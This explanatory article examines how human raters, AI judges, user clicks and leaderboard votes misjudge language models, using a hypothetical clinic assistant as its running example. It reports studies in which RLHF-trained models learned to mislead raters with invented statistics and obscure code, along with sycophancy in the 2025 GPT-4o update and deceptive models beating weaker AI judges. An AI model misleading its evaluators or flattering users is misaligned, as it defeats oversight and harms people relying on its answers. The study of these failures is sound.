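| Reading: a reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming: passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

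Training barely improved the models at either task, but raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs afterwards. The share of wrong programs that the students caught fell from about 70% to 52%. On the reading task, raters did no better than chance after one kind of training and worse than chance after the other.

Lack of effort does not explain this. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions of the model. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But most adults need about a quarter of an hour to read a 5,000-token passage, so the readers had to skim and rely on the model's own argument.

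Training made the model's arguments harder to see through. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which raters noticed. After training, it kept to one side and invented more convincing evidence. One rater approved a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so the students checking them depended more on their own tests, which tended to be few and simple.

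### Did the training cause it?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind this experiment. During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story at all. The training could therefore do little to reward correct answers, but it could still reward answers that sounded convincing. On the programming task, the code truncated roughly a third of the problems.

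Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training based on Chatbot Arena votes, this time with full stories, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They had also switched to a newer model and prompted it to reason step by step. When they kept those changes but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. It did not fall as the reward rose, though, as it had in their reproduction of the original experiment. So the missing text seems to explain why the model failed to improve, but it can't fully explain the original pattern, although Chandna and colleagues write at one point that it does.

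Wen and colleagues said they had limited the information deliberately, because human raters also work with limited information. Many raters do, but a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about a text would hardly hide the text from it. The original paper also did not mention the cuts.

The dispute is about why the model became misleading. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and nothing they found suggests that raters caught more errors than Wen and colleagues reported. The miss rates are still good evidence of how often hurried people accept persuasive wrong answers, but poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF raises that rate. Results from the small models of 2024 are also a weak guide to the size of the effect today.

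Some later evidence suggests that approval and misleading language can rise together. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80%, a 48% increase from the baseline. It also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). These results cover only the model's language and its ratings, so they do not show how often raters missed what the model did.

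### Confident wording, length and references

Raters can also miss errors because a model sounds sure of itself. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told several models to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way, and hid these instructions from the raters. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each reply. The researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

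The crowdworkers reported too few factual errors, especially in assertive replies and less so in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious replies than in replies written without instructions about tone, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious replies tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be false. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels were not strictly unbiased.

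More assertive replies also received higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Raters may see a reply as more assertive because they think it is good, so the correlation does not show that an assertive tone raised the scores.

A single quality score can hide factual errors too. In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers score replies from 1 to 5 and another group mark specific errors. Refusals to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Raters can easily see a refusal but have to look up a fact to check it.

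Raters also let a general impression affect their specific answers. The researchers included some replies written for a different question. The crowdworkers marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, although they were instructed to judge facts regardless of the question. A rater who dislikes a reply may therefore report errors that are not there. The clinic could reduce this by having one person check the dose and another judge the tone.

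Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, saw similar habits in people rating chatbots from 2025, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Three evaluators judged replies to 23 questions over three rounds, and two analysts then reviewed the replies and the judgements. The evaluators tended to reward long answers and long lists of references, even when these references were irrelevant or did not work. One evaluator marked down an answer as too brief, though the analysts thought it clear and complete.

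Some of the questions were about things that do not exist. When asked what had changed in a new "UNESCO Charter on AI Education", Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, but then listed changes anyway. None of the three evaluators reported the contradiction. They were academics who knew the purpose of the experiment, so ignorance of AI errors or general inattention to them is unlikely to explain why they didn't report it.

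The study is too small to give a miss rate, and everyone involved belonged to the same research team. It also can't separate the effect of length from that of other features, because the researchers did not vary length on its own. Oliveira and colleagues cite work by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer answers increased users' trust even when they were less accurate. Together with the results from 2023, this makes it likely that surface features still mislead raters, but it doesn't show how often.

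### When the rater sees only part of what happened

None of these experiments involved an agent, a model that carries out a long series of actions such as searching files, sending messages or editing code. Someone checking an agent's work may see only its final summary or a few of its steps. The reading task comes closest to this situation, because the raters had no time to read the whole passage and had to rely on the model's account of it.

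A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the clinic's assistant also manages appointments, that one job takes 100 steps, and that in one of those steps the assistant cancels the wrong patient's visit. A rater reads five steps chosen at random, so she has a 5% chance of seeing the mistake. Say she flags 70% of jobs in which she sees a mistake and 5% of jobs in which she doesn't. Her sensitivity is then

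$$0.05 \times 0.70 + 0.95 \times 0.05 \approx 0.08.$$

The rater flags about 8% of the faulty jobs and 5% of the sound ones, so her flag barely helps distinguish the two. If the mistake left visible traces in ten of the steps, she would have a 42% chance of seeing at least one, and she would flag 32% of the faulty jobs.

Reading every cancellation would bring her sensitivity back to about 70% for this mistake, though she would still miss mistakes in steps that nobody had thought to check. If she reads only the assistant's summary, her sensitivity depends on whether the summary mentions the wrong cancellation.

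### What helps, and by how much?

More time should help raters, but Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit. The best available evidence is that, before RLHF, their raters, who had three minutes, disagreed with the untimed panels on 41–43% of the model's answers. Extra time alone would probably not have removed all of that disagreement, because each panel also combined the answers of several people.

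Better tests could make raters much more likely to notice wrong programs. One wrong program from the trained model passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. If the rater had drawn three tests at random from the full set, the program would have passed all three only about 2% of the time (0.268³). The rater's own tests missed the errors because they covered simple cases, which the program handled correctly. The researchers chose this single example to illustrate the problem, so the typical gain is likely to be smaller.

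A source helps only if the rater opens it and checks that it supports the claim. In Oliveira and colleagues' study, ChatGPT explained how recent changes to Portugal's health service would benefit patients, and cited a 2021 article about the service's managers. Anyone who read the article could see that it didn't support the claim, but a rater who only counted references would have given the answer credit for it. The clinic could put the official dosing leaflet beside each reply and ask the rater to copy out the line that confirms the dose.

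Experts can recognise errors that other people can't, such as a dangerous combination of drugs, but expertise does not make up for a lack of time. The students in Wen and colleagues' study were experienced Python programmers but still approved almost half of the trained model's wrong programs. Hosking and colleagues suggest using a selected pool of trained raters with an incentive to be accurate, but they did not test how much this would help.

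### Can another model do the checking?

A second model can help a human rater decide by criticising an answer, writing tests for it, or arguing the opposite case. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had tried all of these, but that most had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones raters most need help with.

The second model can also be wrong. *Evaluation of Small Language Models for Arabic Language Processing* (Alsubhi, Alhusayni and colleagues, 2026) used three AI judges to score answers from twelve models to 240 questions. On 561 of the 2,880 answers, about 19%, the judges' scores differed by at least 3 points on a scale from 0 to 5. People then reviewed these cases. The most common source of disagreement was questions that needed exact mathematical or logical checking, where judges sometimes rewarded wrong answers or penalised right ones. In some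 cases a judge's score did not match its written explanation.

Judges disagreed this strongly on 38.2% of answers to logical reasoning questions, but on only 7.3% of answers to questions about given evidence. These percentages don't measure how often the judges were wrong, because if all three gave a wrong answer full marks, there was no disagreement to flag and nobody reviewed the answer.

Weak judges may do especially badly against a stronger model that is trying to deceive them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, report that AI judges did worse than random guessing when they faced deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. They propose a method called peer prediction, in which the weaker model never has to decide which answer is right. It estimates how likely model B's answer is, first without seeing model A's answer and then after seeing it. Model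 A scores

$$\log P(\text{B's answer} \mid \text{A's answer}) - \log P(\text{B's answer}).$$

If A's answer raises the estimated probability from 0.2 to 0.4, A scores log 2, or about 0.69. If it changes nothing, A scores zero. The scoring is meant to reward informative, honest answers, which should help to predict what others will say. Every model takes a turn in each role, and the scores add up across pairs.

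Qiu and colleagues found that this method resisted deception better as the size gap between the models and the one doing the predicting grew, and that it still worked when the models were more than 100 times larger. They also prove that no model gains by deceiving if the others are honest, assuming all the models start from the same beliefs about which answers are likely. A second proof relaxes this assumption for large and varied groups, but gives a weaker guarantee. However, a model can honestly report something false. If several models had learned the same mistaken dose, their answers would predict each other well and could all score highly.

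These results concern AI judges working alone, and a person working with an AI critic may do better or worse than either alone. The clinic can find out by giving raters the same kinds of known errors with and without the critic, and counting both catches and false alarms. Suppose 15 of 1,000 replies are wrong, and the critic raises the share of wrong replies a rater catches from 70% to 85% but also raises the share of correct replies she flags from 5% to 10%. She would catch about two more wrong replies and raise about 49 more false alarms.

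### Correcting a measured rate

If the clinic knows how often a rater misses errors and raises false alarms, it can estimate the true error rate from her flags. The flags include the errors she catches and the clean replies she flags by mistake:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times (1 - \text{specificity}).$$

Solving for the true rate gives what epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

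$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Suppose the rater has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, and flags 6% of replies. The estimate is

$$\frac{0.06 + 0.95 - 1}{0.70 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.01}{0.65} \approx 1.5\%.$$

In 1,000 replies, she would raise 60 flags, about 11 of them right and 49 false alarms. She would also miss about 5 wrong replies. The correction improves the estimate of how many replies are wrong, but it can't show which flags are right.

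The result depends heavily on specificity when errors are rare. The table shows the estimated true rate when the observed rate is 6%.

| Specificity | Sensitivity 0.50 | Sensitivity 0.70 | Sensitivity 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 2.2% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.96 | 4.3% | 3.0% | 2.3% |

So a change of one percentage point in specificity can double the estimate or reduce it to zero. To measure a specificity of about 95% to within one percentage point, the clinic would need the rater's verdicts on about 1,800 replies it knows to be clean. Chance also affects the 6% flag rate, so even if the clinic knew both error rates exactly, 60 flags in 1,000 replies would be consistent with a true rate from zero to about 3.8%.

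The formula can also give impossible answers. If the rater flagged only 4% of replies, it would estimate that −1.5% of them were wrong. Either she flagged unusually few by chance, or her specificity is higher than the clinic thought. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, she flags wrong and clean replies at the same rate, so her flags contain no information and the formula divides by zero. The rater who read five steps out of 100 comes close to this, so the formula would multiply any error in her observed rate by about 30.

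A less visible failure occurs when the clinic measures the rater's sensitivity on one kind of error and applies the result to another. Errors that staff plant may be easier to spot than those a model makes, and the model's errors can change when it is updated. Suppose 10% of replies are wrong and the rater's sensitivity is 0.70, so she flags 11.5% of replies. A new version makes as many errors, but they are harder to spot, and her sensitivity falls to 0.52, as it did for the students. She now flags 9.7%. If the clinic still uses the old sensitivity, its corrected estimate falls from 10% to 7.2%, and the new version looks like an improvement.

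The same problem affects comparisons between models. As long as raters do better than chance, applying the same correction to two models never changes which one looks worse. A single correction therefore could not have fixed the results from Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, who ranked cautious and ordinary replies in the wrong order. The clinic would need to test its raters separately on each model's errors.

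To do this, the clinic has to carefully check a random sample of each model's replies, including replies that nobody flagged. The share of wrong replies in that sample is already an estimate of the true rate, and it doesn't depend on the raters. The clinic may not need the correction if the sample is large, but if it is small, the raters' flags on thousands of other replies can make the estimate more precise, provided the careful checkers are right. For questions on which careful experts disagree, there is no true rate to estimate.

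## What do thumbs, votes and satisfaction ratings measure?

Most people who judge the clinic's assistant are patients, not raters. Suppose the clinic adds thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below each reply, and the woman who asked about her tablet presses thumbs-down. The clinic learns that she disliked the reply, but not whether she objected to the dosing advice or to the remark about reminders.

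A click records a user's judgement of the reply. Developers run into problems when they use clicks as evidence of something else, such as whether the model is accurate or good for its users.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's flagship model, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company already trained the model on several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

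OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's general behaviour before the launch, and a fourth soon after it.

| Evidence | What it showed | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results | Sycophancy, because no launch test tracked it |
| An A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version and compared their clicks, preferences and usage | These users seemed to like it | Whether they liked it because it agreed with them |
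| Expert testers who spent time talking to the model | Some said that it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style | The specific problem, since nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Early use after launch, including user feedback | By the third day, that the behaviour was unacceptable | The chance to act before the public was exposed |

OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable numbers and decided to launch. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

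The company later said that the launch was the wrong decision and that it should have paid more attention to the testers. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also one of the test's measures. A model that had learned to please people would do well on that measure whether or not it helped them more.

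An average can also hide a problem in one kind of conversation. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, wonders whether the new version was a better assistant in most conversations and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If approval rose by 2 percentage points in the 95% of conversations that were routine and fell by 20 points in the rest, overall approval would still rise by 0.9 points.

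Developers shouldn't always trust testers over numbers. Lambert quotes Jeff Bezos's rule that when data and anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right, but he also notes that odd-feeling models are common in AI development. How strongly the testers' unease suggested a bad update depends on how often they feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine, which OpenAI doesn't report. If testers are uneasy about 90% of bad updates and 50% of good ones, their unease has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8. If they are uneasy about just 10% of good ones, the ratio is 9.

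The cause is also less certain than the behaviour. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, but it reports no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal, which would have tested this. The case shows that a sycophantic model can do well on measures of approval, but not how much the thumbs signal contributed to the sycophancy.

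### Do people prefer a model that agrees with them?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people, in which the researchers controlled who got flattering replies. In two, participants imagined themselves as someone whom online commenters had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, then read an AI reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what that person had done. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

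| Experiment | People | Effect on rated quality (seven-point scale) | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | +0.64 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +0.90 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +25% | −10% |

In all three experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality. They also trusted the source more and were more willing to use it again. Some participants described the sycophantic models as objective or fair, so asking users to rate a model's fairness might not have revealed the sycophancy.

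The imagined conflicts give the clearest evidence that approval and good advice can differ, because other people had already judged the person to be at fault. No outsiders had judged the real conflicts, so some of those participants may have been in the right, and a model that persuaded them to apologise would not have served them better.

The experiments also compared agreement only with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues explain that they included no neutral reply because people often took supposedly neutral ones as implicit support. The higher ratings for agreement could therefore mean that people like flattery, dislike criticism, or both.

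Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini, each with different instructions. The "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. Two versions were sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. The fourth was an ordinary assistant, included as a baseline, with no special instructions about accuracy or agreement. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics. In the other, 198 people used one of the versions to get feedback on emails they had written.

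Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the baseline. Their ratings of the two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from their ratings of the baseline.

This suggests people penalise disagreement more than they reward extra flattery. However, the baseline was already fairly sycophantic. On one set of questions, the baseline agreed with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, against 54.8% for the objective version and 89.5% for the strongly sycophantic one. Each version had only about 50 users per study, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference as small as the one in Cheng and colleagues' live chats.

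The ratings did not distinguish models that behaved very differently under pressure. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong or alternative answer to a factual question, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. But the human participants were discussing opinions and emails, so most of them probably never saw the model abandon a correct answer. Their satisfaction ratings therefore didn't measure those errors and are not evidence that participants approved of them.

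Naveed and Fain found that the better-liked assistant did not lead to significantly better final emails, or to a significant difference in how often people changed their opinions. People who talked to the objective version were more likely than baseline users to lose confidence in their opinions. That may be a good result if their confidence was too high, but it could also help explain why they were less satisfied.

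Naveed and Fain cite work by Rathje and colleagues, which found that sycophantic conversations about politics made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Naveed and Fain also list it among studies in which people trusted and preferred sycophantic replies.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes some ChatGPT users who decided its feedback was meaningless because it would validate any position. Others, including some who used ChatGPT for emotional support, said the validation had helped them. An average satisfaction score would combine the two groups, and it would count people who hadn't noticed the flattery as satisfied.

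### Approval in real conversations

People taking part in an experiment may not rate replies as they would at home. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at thumbs that people had given in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic. They sampled more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and used a model, Claude Opus 4.5, to look for signs of what they call disempowerment potential. This means that a conversation could do one of three things:

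- lead the user to false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion;
- replace the user's moral judgement with the model's, for example by declaring a partner "toxic";
- take over a personal decision, for example by scripting every message to a romantic interest.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of these kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. The pattern held across subject areas, so it does not just reflect a difference between, say, coding and relationship advice.

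The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually occurred. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs still had above-average approval, but approval was well below average when users had apparently acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgement that was not theirs.

The low approval is partly a result of the method. The classifier often recognised these last two harms because the user had expressed regret, and people who regret something are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The false beliefs are more informative, because someone who believes a false claim has no reason to mark it down. Thumbs are therefore least likely to reveal harms the user is unaware of.

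These results do not show that people approved because of the potential harm. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. People who turn to an assistant for reassurance may also tend to give a thumbs-up whatever it tells them.

The classifier could be wrong too. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate, severe). This test is lenient because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

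Developers can also train on preference data other than raw clicks, which may behave differently. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model (a type of reward model) that Anthropic had built to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated up to 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select the best. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as the replies overall. The preference model did not reproduce the users' apparent preference for disempowering replies, but selecting with it did not make them less common either.

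### Who clicks?

All of these ratings come from people who chose to give them. Lambert writes that people press thumbs-down out of frustration, but he has long wondered who regularly presses thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues warn that rated conversations differ from ordinary ones and may contain more problems.

A small difference in who clicks can change the totals a lot. Suppose the clinic's assistant sends 10,000 replies, of which 1,000 are bad. Patients mark down 5% of the bad replies and 0.5% of the good ones. The clinic receives 95 clicks, 50 on bad replies and 45 on good ones. Only about 1% of replies get a thumbs-down, although 10% are bad. Nearly half of the clicks are on good replies, even though a patient is ten times as likely to mark down a bad reply as a good one.

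If the clinic makes the button larger and people click twice as often, complaints double to 190 even though the assistant's behaviour has not changed. The table adds two cases in which its behaviour does change.

| What changes | Bad replies | Clicks on bad replies | Clicks on good replies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| People click twice as often | 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 190 |
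| The assistant gives half as many bad replies | 500 | 25 | 48 | 73 |
| The assistant gives 50% more bad replies but flatters patients, who mark down only 3% of them | 1,500 | 45 | 43 | 88 |

Halving the number of bad replies reduces complaints by only about a quarter, because most of the remaining complaints are about good replies. In the last row, complaints fall even though the assistant has become worse.

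The clinic can account for the larger button's effect on ratings by randomly assigning patients to two versions of the assistant, with the same buttons and over the same period, and comparing the results. Anything that affects both versions' ratings equally then cancels out. Random assignment doesn't solve the problem in the last row, because the assistant itself changes how readily people complain.

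The approval rate, the share of clicks that are thumbs-up, is no more reliable. If patients give a thumbs-up to 1% of good replies and to none of the bad ones, the clinic gets 90 thumbs-up and 95 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 49%. If the clinic then adds a message inviting satisfied patients to leave a rating, and this triples the thumbs-up to 270, the approval rate rises to 74%, again with no change in the replies.

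The mix of complaints can also shift as a model improves. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of disempowerment became more common in Claude's rated conversations over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. They suggest this may be partly because people had fewer basic failures to complain about. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations show such signs and 600 are complaints about basic failures. If those complaints fall to 200, the same 50 conversations make up 8.3% of the remaining 600, up from 5%. The researchers could not tell how much of the rise this effect explained. Users may also have become more willing to confide in the model, or its behaviour may have changed.

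The clinic would learn more by asking a random sample of patients for a rating. Suppose it asks 1,000 patients and 300 answer, 60 of whom are dissatisfied. That is 20% of those who answered, but the share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 6%, if everyone who didn't answer was satisfied, to 76%, if they were all dissatisfied. The range is wide, but the clinic at least knows how many people didn't answer. It should also count patients as well as clicks, since one annoyed patient can press the button 20 times.

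### Does the description of a model change its rating?

Users often know a model's name and reputation before they try it. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested whether this affects their ratings. They used three GPT models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and three Claude models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Each of 162 participants first saw a web page that introduced a model by name and gave scores for its reasoning, speed and creativity. A third of the participants then used that model, a third used a weaker one (for example, GPT-3.5 after reading about GPT-5), and a third used a stronger one.

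Everyone did three tasks with the model. They tried to recreate a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and invented funny phrases to fit sets of initials. They rated the model before the first task and after the last.

The description affected the ratings people gave before they used the model. On a seven-point scale of perceived intelligence, people who read an inflated description gave an average of 5.46, and people who read an understated one gave 4.79. After using the model, the first group lowered its ratings and the second raised its own. According to Morabito and colleagues, the gap narrowed but did not close.

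The description had no significant effect on the quality of the finished work, which GPT-5 scored without knowing what participants had read. Quality depended on which model people had actually used. Stronger models led to better job messages and phrases but made no clear difference to the pictures, probably because the same image generator drew all of them.

The title of the paper claims more than the experiment can support. The researchers list statistical tests for the gap before use and for the change in each person's ratings, but not for the gap that remained afterwards. The change doesn't show whether a gap remained. Even if people had completely forgotten the description, those who had read an inflated one would have lowered their ratings the most, because they started highest.

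But two-thirds of the people given inflated descriptions were using the weakest models, and two-thirds of those given understated descriptions were using the strongest. If the first group still gave higher ratings at the end, as the researchers report, the descriptions may have influenced ratings more than the raw gap suggests.

The paper also reports that the quality of people's work did not predict how much their ratings changed, while their sense of whether the model had met their expectations did. Users may still care about quality, since someone who expects good work from GPT-5 and gets it has no reason to change her rating. The quality scores were also noisy, which makes any relationship harder to detect. Their correlation with the average scores of human judges was only 0.30, and the judges agreed with each other no better.

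The study was also limited to 54 people per type of description, all in the United States and recruited through one platform, who used the model in a single session. All six models were old by late 2026. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the researchers can't tell whether the description mattered most for the funny phrases because that task was the most open-ended or because it came last.

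Cheng and colleagues found a similar effect from a much simpler description. In their second experiment, some participants believed that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those who thought it came from a person rated the quality of the same text 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale. The label did not change how strongly the reply influenced participants.

The clinic could therefore get different ratings for the same assistant by introducing it to some patients as a new medical AI and to others as an automated help page. To compare two models, it should hide their names and describe them in the same way. Morabito and colleagues suggest that evaluators who cannot do this should measure people's expectations beforehand and adjust for them.

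### Public preference votes

Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, hides the names of the two models until after the vote. Morabito and colleagues argue that such voting data partly reflects expectations, but their participants all knew, or thought they knew, which model they were using. Their result therefore applies to the Arena only where voters can guess which model wrote a reply.

Leaderboards of this kind turn votes into scores by assuming that the chance of one model beating another depends on the difference between their scores, $R_A$ and $R_B$:

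$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of votes, and one with a 20-point lead wins about 53%. Models close in rank can therefore differ very little in how often voters prefer them.

**Style.** Longer and more confident replies can win approval without being more accurate, as the raters' missed errors showed. Suppose two models are equally good, but model A writes the longer reply 80% of the time, and voters choose the longer reply 60% of the time whichever model wrote it. Model A then wins 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of votes, a lead of about 42 Elo points.

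Analysts can correct for this with style control, which adds the difference in style to the formula for the vote:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{A beats B})}{P(\text{B beats A})} = a - b + c\,d,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the two models, $d$ is how much longer A's reply is, and $c$ is how much voters favour length. The analyst estimates all of these from the votes. In the example, A wins 60% of the time when its reply is longer and 40% when it is shorter, so the two models come out equal once length is taken into account.

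This correction only removes preferences for features the analyst has measured. If the analyst has measured length and bullet points but not flattery, a preference for flattery will remain. The correction can also remove preferences that are justified, such as when voters prefer a longer reply because it includes a useful warning and the correction treats part of that preference as bias.

A developer can test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one that scores best. Lambert points to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper led by Cohere Labs about how companies may use a lack of transparency at LMArena to raise their scores. He adds that LMArena has issued several responses.

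With about 1,200 votes against similar opponents, a model's score has a standard error of about 10 points. If a company tests ten equally good versions this way, the highest scorer will on average land about 15 points above its true level through luck alone. An operator can remove this advantage by scoring the chosen version only on new votes.

If the versions really differ in how well they please voters, new votes will not remove the winner's advantage. A company that tests ten personalities and keeps the most popular one has then learned something real about what voters prefer. But it has also selected for whatever wins votes, as OpenAI did when it trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the winner may not be better in other respects.

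**Manipulation.** A small number of dishonest votes can matter when models are close. Suppose a model wins 600 of 1,200 honest votes, and someone adds 60 false votes in its favour. The model then has 660 of 1,260 votes, or 52.4%, and its score rises by about 17 points.

To cast those votes, the cheat has to recognise the model without seeing its name. Asking the model who made it may be enough, and some models have a recognisable style. Operators can discard votes from conversations that reveal a model's identity, limit how often each person votes, and look for accounts that almost always favour one company. These measures should catch crude attempts, but a cheat who votes honestly most of the time is much harder to distinguish from a loyal user.

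Careless votes make good and bad models look more alike. If 20% of voters choose at random, a model that would win 60% of careful votes wins only 58%. The models' ranking does not change if the carelessness affects all of them equally.

### What votes measure well

Votes are good evidence of which reply people prefer immediately after reading the replies. Unlike a paid rater, the person who votes on Chatbot Arena also wrote the prompt. This helps her judge the reply, but Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person does both. Someone who didn't write the prompt has less reason to be pleased when a model agrees with the user.

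Public rankings also track some differences in ability. Morabito and colleagues used them to sort their models into weak, middling and strong, and the quality of people's work rose in the same order. This is modest support, because the differences between the models were large and another model scored the work. It doesn't show that a 10-point lead matters to users.

Votes are most useful when the voter can see everything that matters. A patient can tell at once whether a reply is in the wrong language, ignores her question or is hard to follow. She usually can't tell whether the dose is right, and she may not know for months whether the advice was good for her. The clinic could have a pharmacist check two versions of the same dosing advice and then let patients vote on which is clearer.

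## When users say a model has got worse, are they right?

Users who say that a model has got worse are comparing today's replies with their memory of earlier ones, whereas people voting on two replies can see both. Memory is a poor record of quality, but users have noticed real faults that the developer's own tests had missed.

In August and September 2025, and again in March and April 2026, users complained that Claude had got worse. Both times Anthropic investigated and confirmed that something had gone wrong. Its published accounts are the main evidence in both cases, and outsiders can't check most of the figures. Its admissions are fairly credible, because a company gains little by inventing faults in its own product, but its denials of bad motives are weaker evidence.

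### Three bugs in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs. The first began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sharply increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted.

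The second bug began on 25 August and occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A reply in English might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. The third bug came from new code for choosing the next token, which exposed a fault in a compiler. A compiler is the software that translates the model's calculations into instructions for the chips, and the fault meant that the model sometimes dropped its most probable next token. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

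Users who reported worse replies were therefore right about what they saw. Anthropic denied that it lowers quality when demand is high, which was one suspected cause. On this account, a user who blamed heavy traffic would have been wrong to think the drop was intentional, but close to one of the triggers, since a change in load balancing spread the first bug.

Anthropic gives several reasons why its checks missed the bugs. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark that scores only the final result may show little change. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with a routine change made the same day. Anthropic has since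 promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, where a routing error would show up.

### Why a test can miss what some users see constantly

Even a test on the live system could easily have missed the first bug in early August. If 0.8% of requests are affected independently, the chance that 100 test prompts include at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.992^{100} \approx 55\%.$$

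A tester would need 373 prompts to raise that chance to 95%. Even a test that includes an affected request might not reveal the bug, because a model working normally also fails some tasks. Suppose Sonnet 4 passes 80% of a set of tasks normally and 40% when its requests are misrouted. The last column of the table shows how many tasks a tester would need before and after the change to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant drop.

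| Share of requests affected | Chance that 100 prompts include one | Overall pass rate | Tasks needed before and after |
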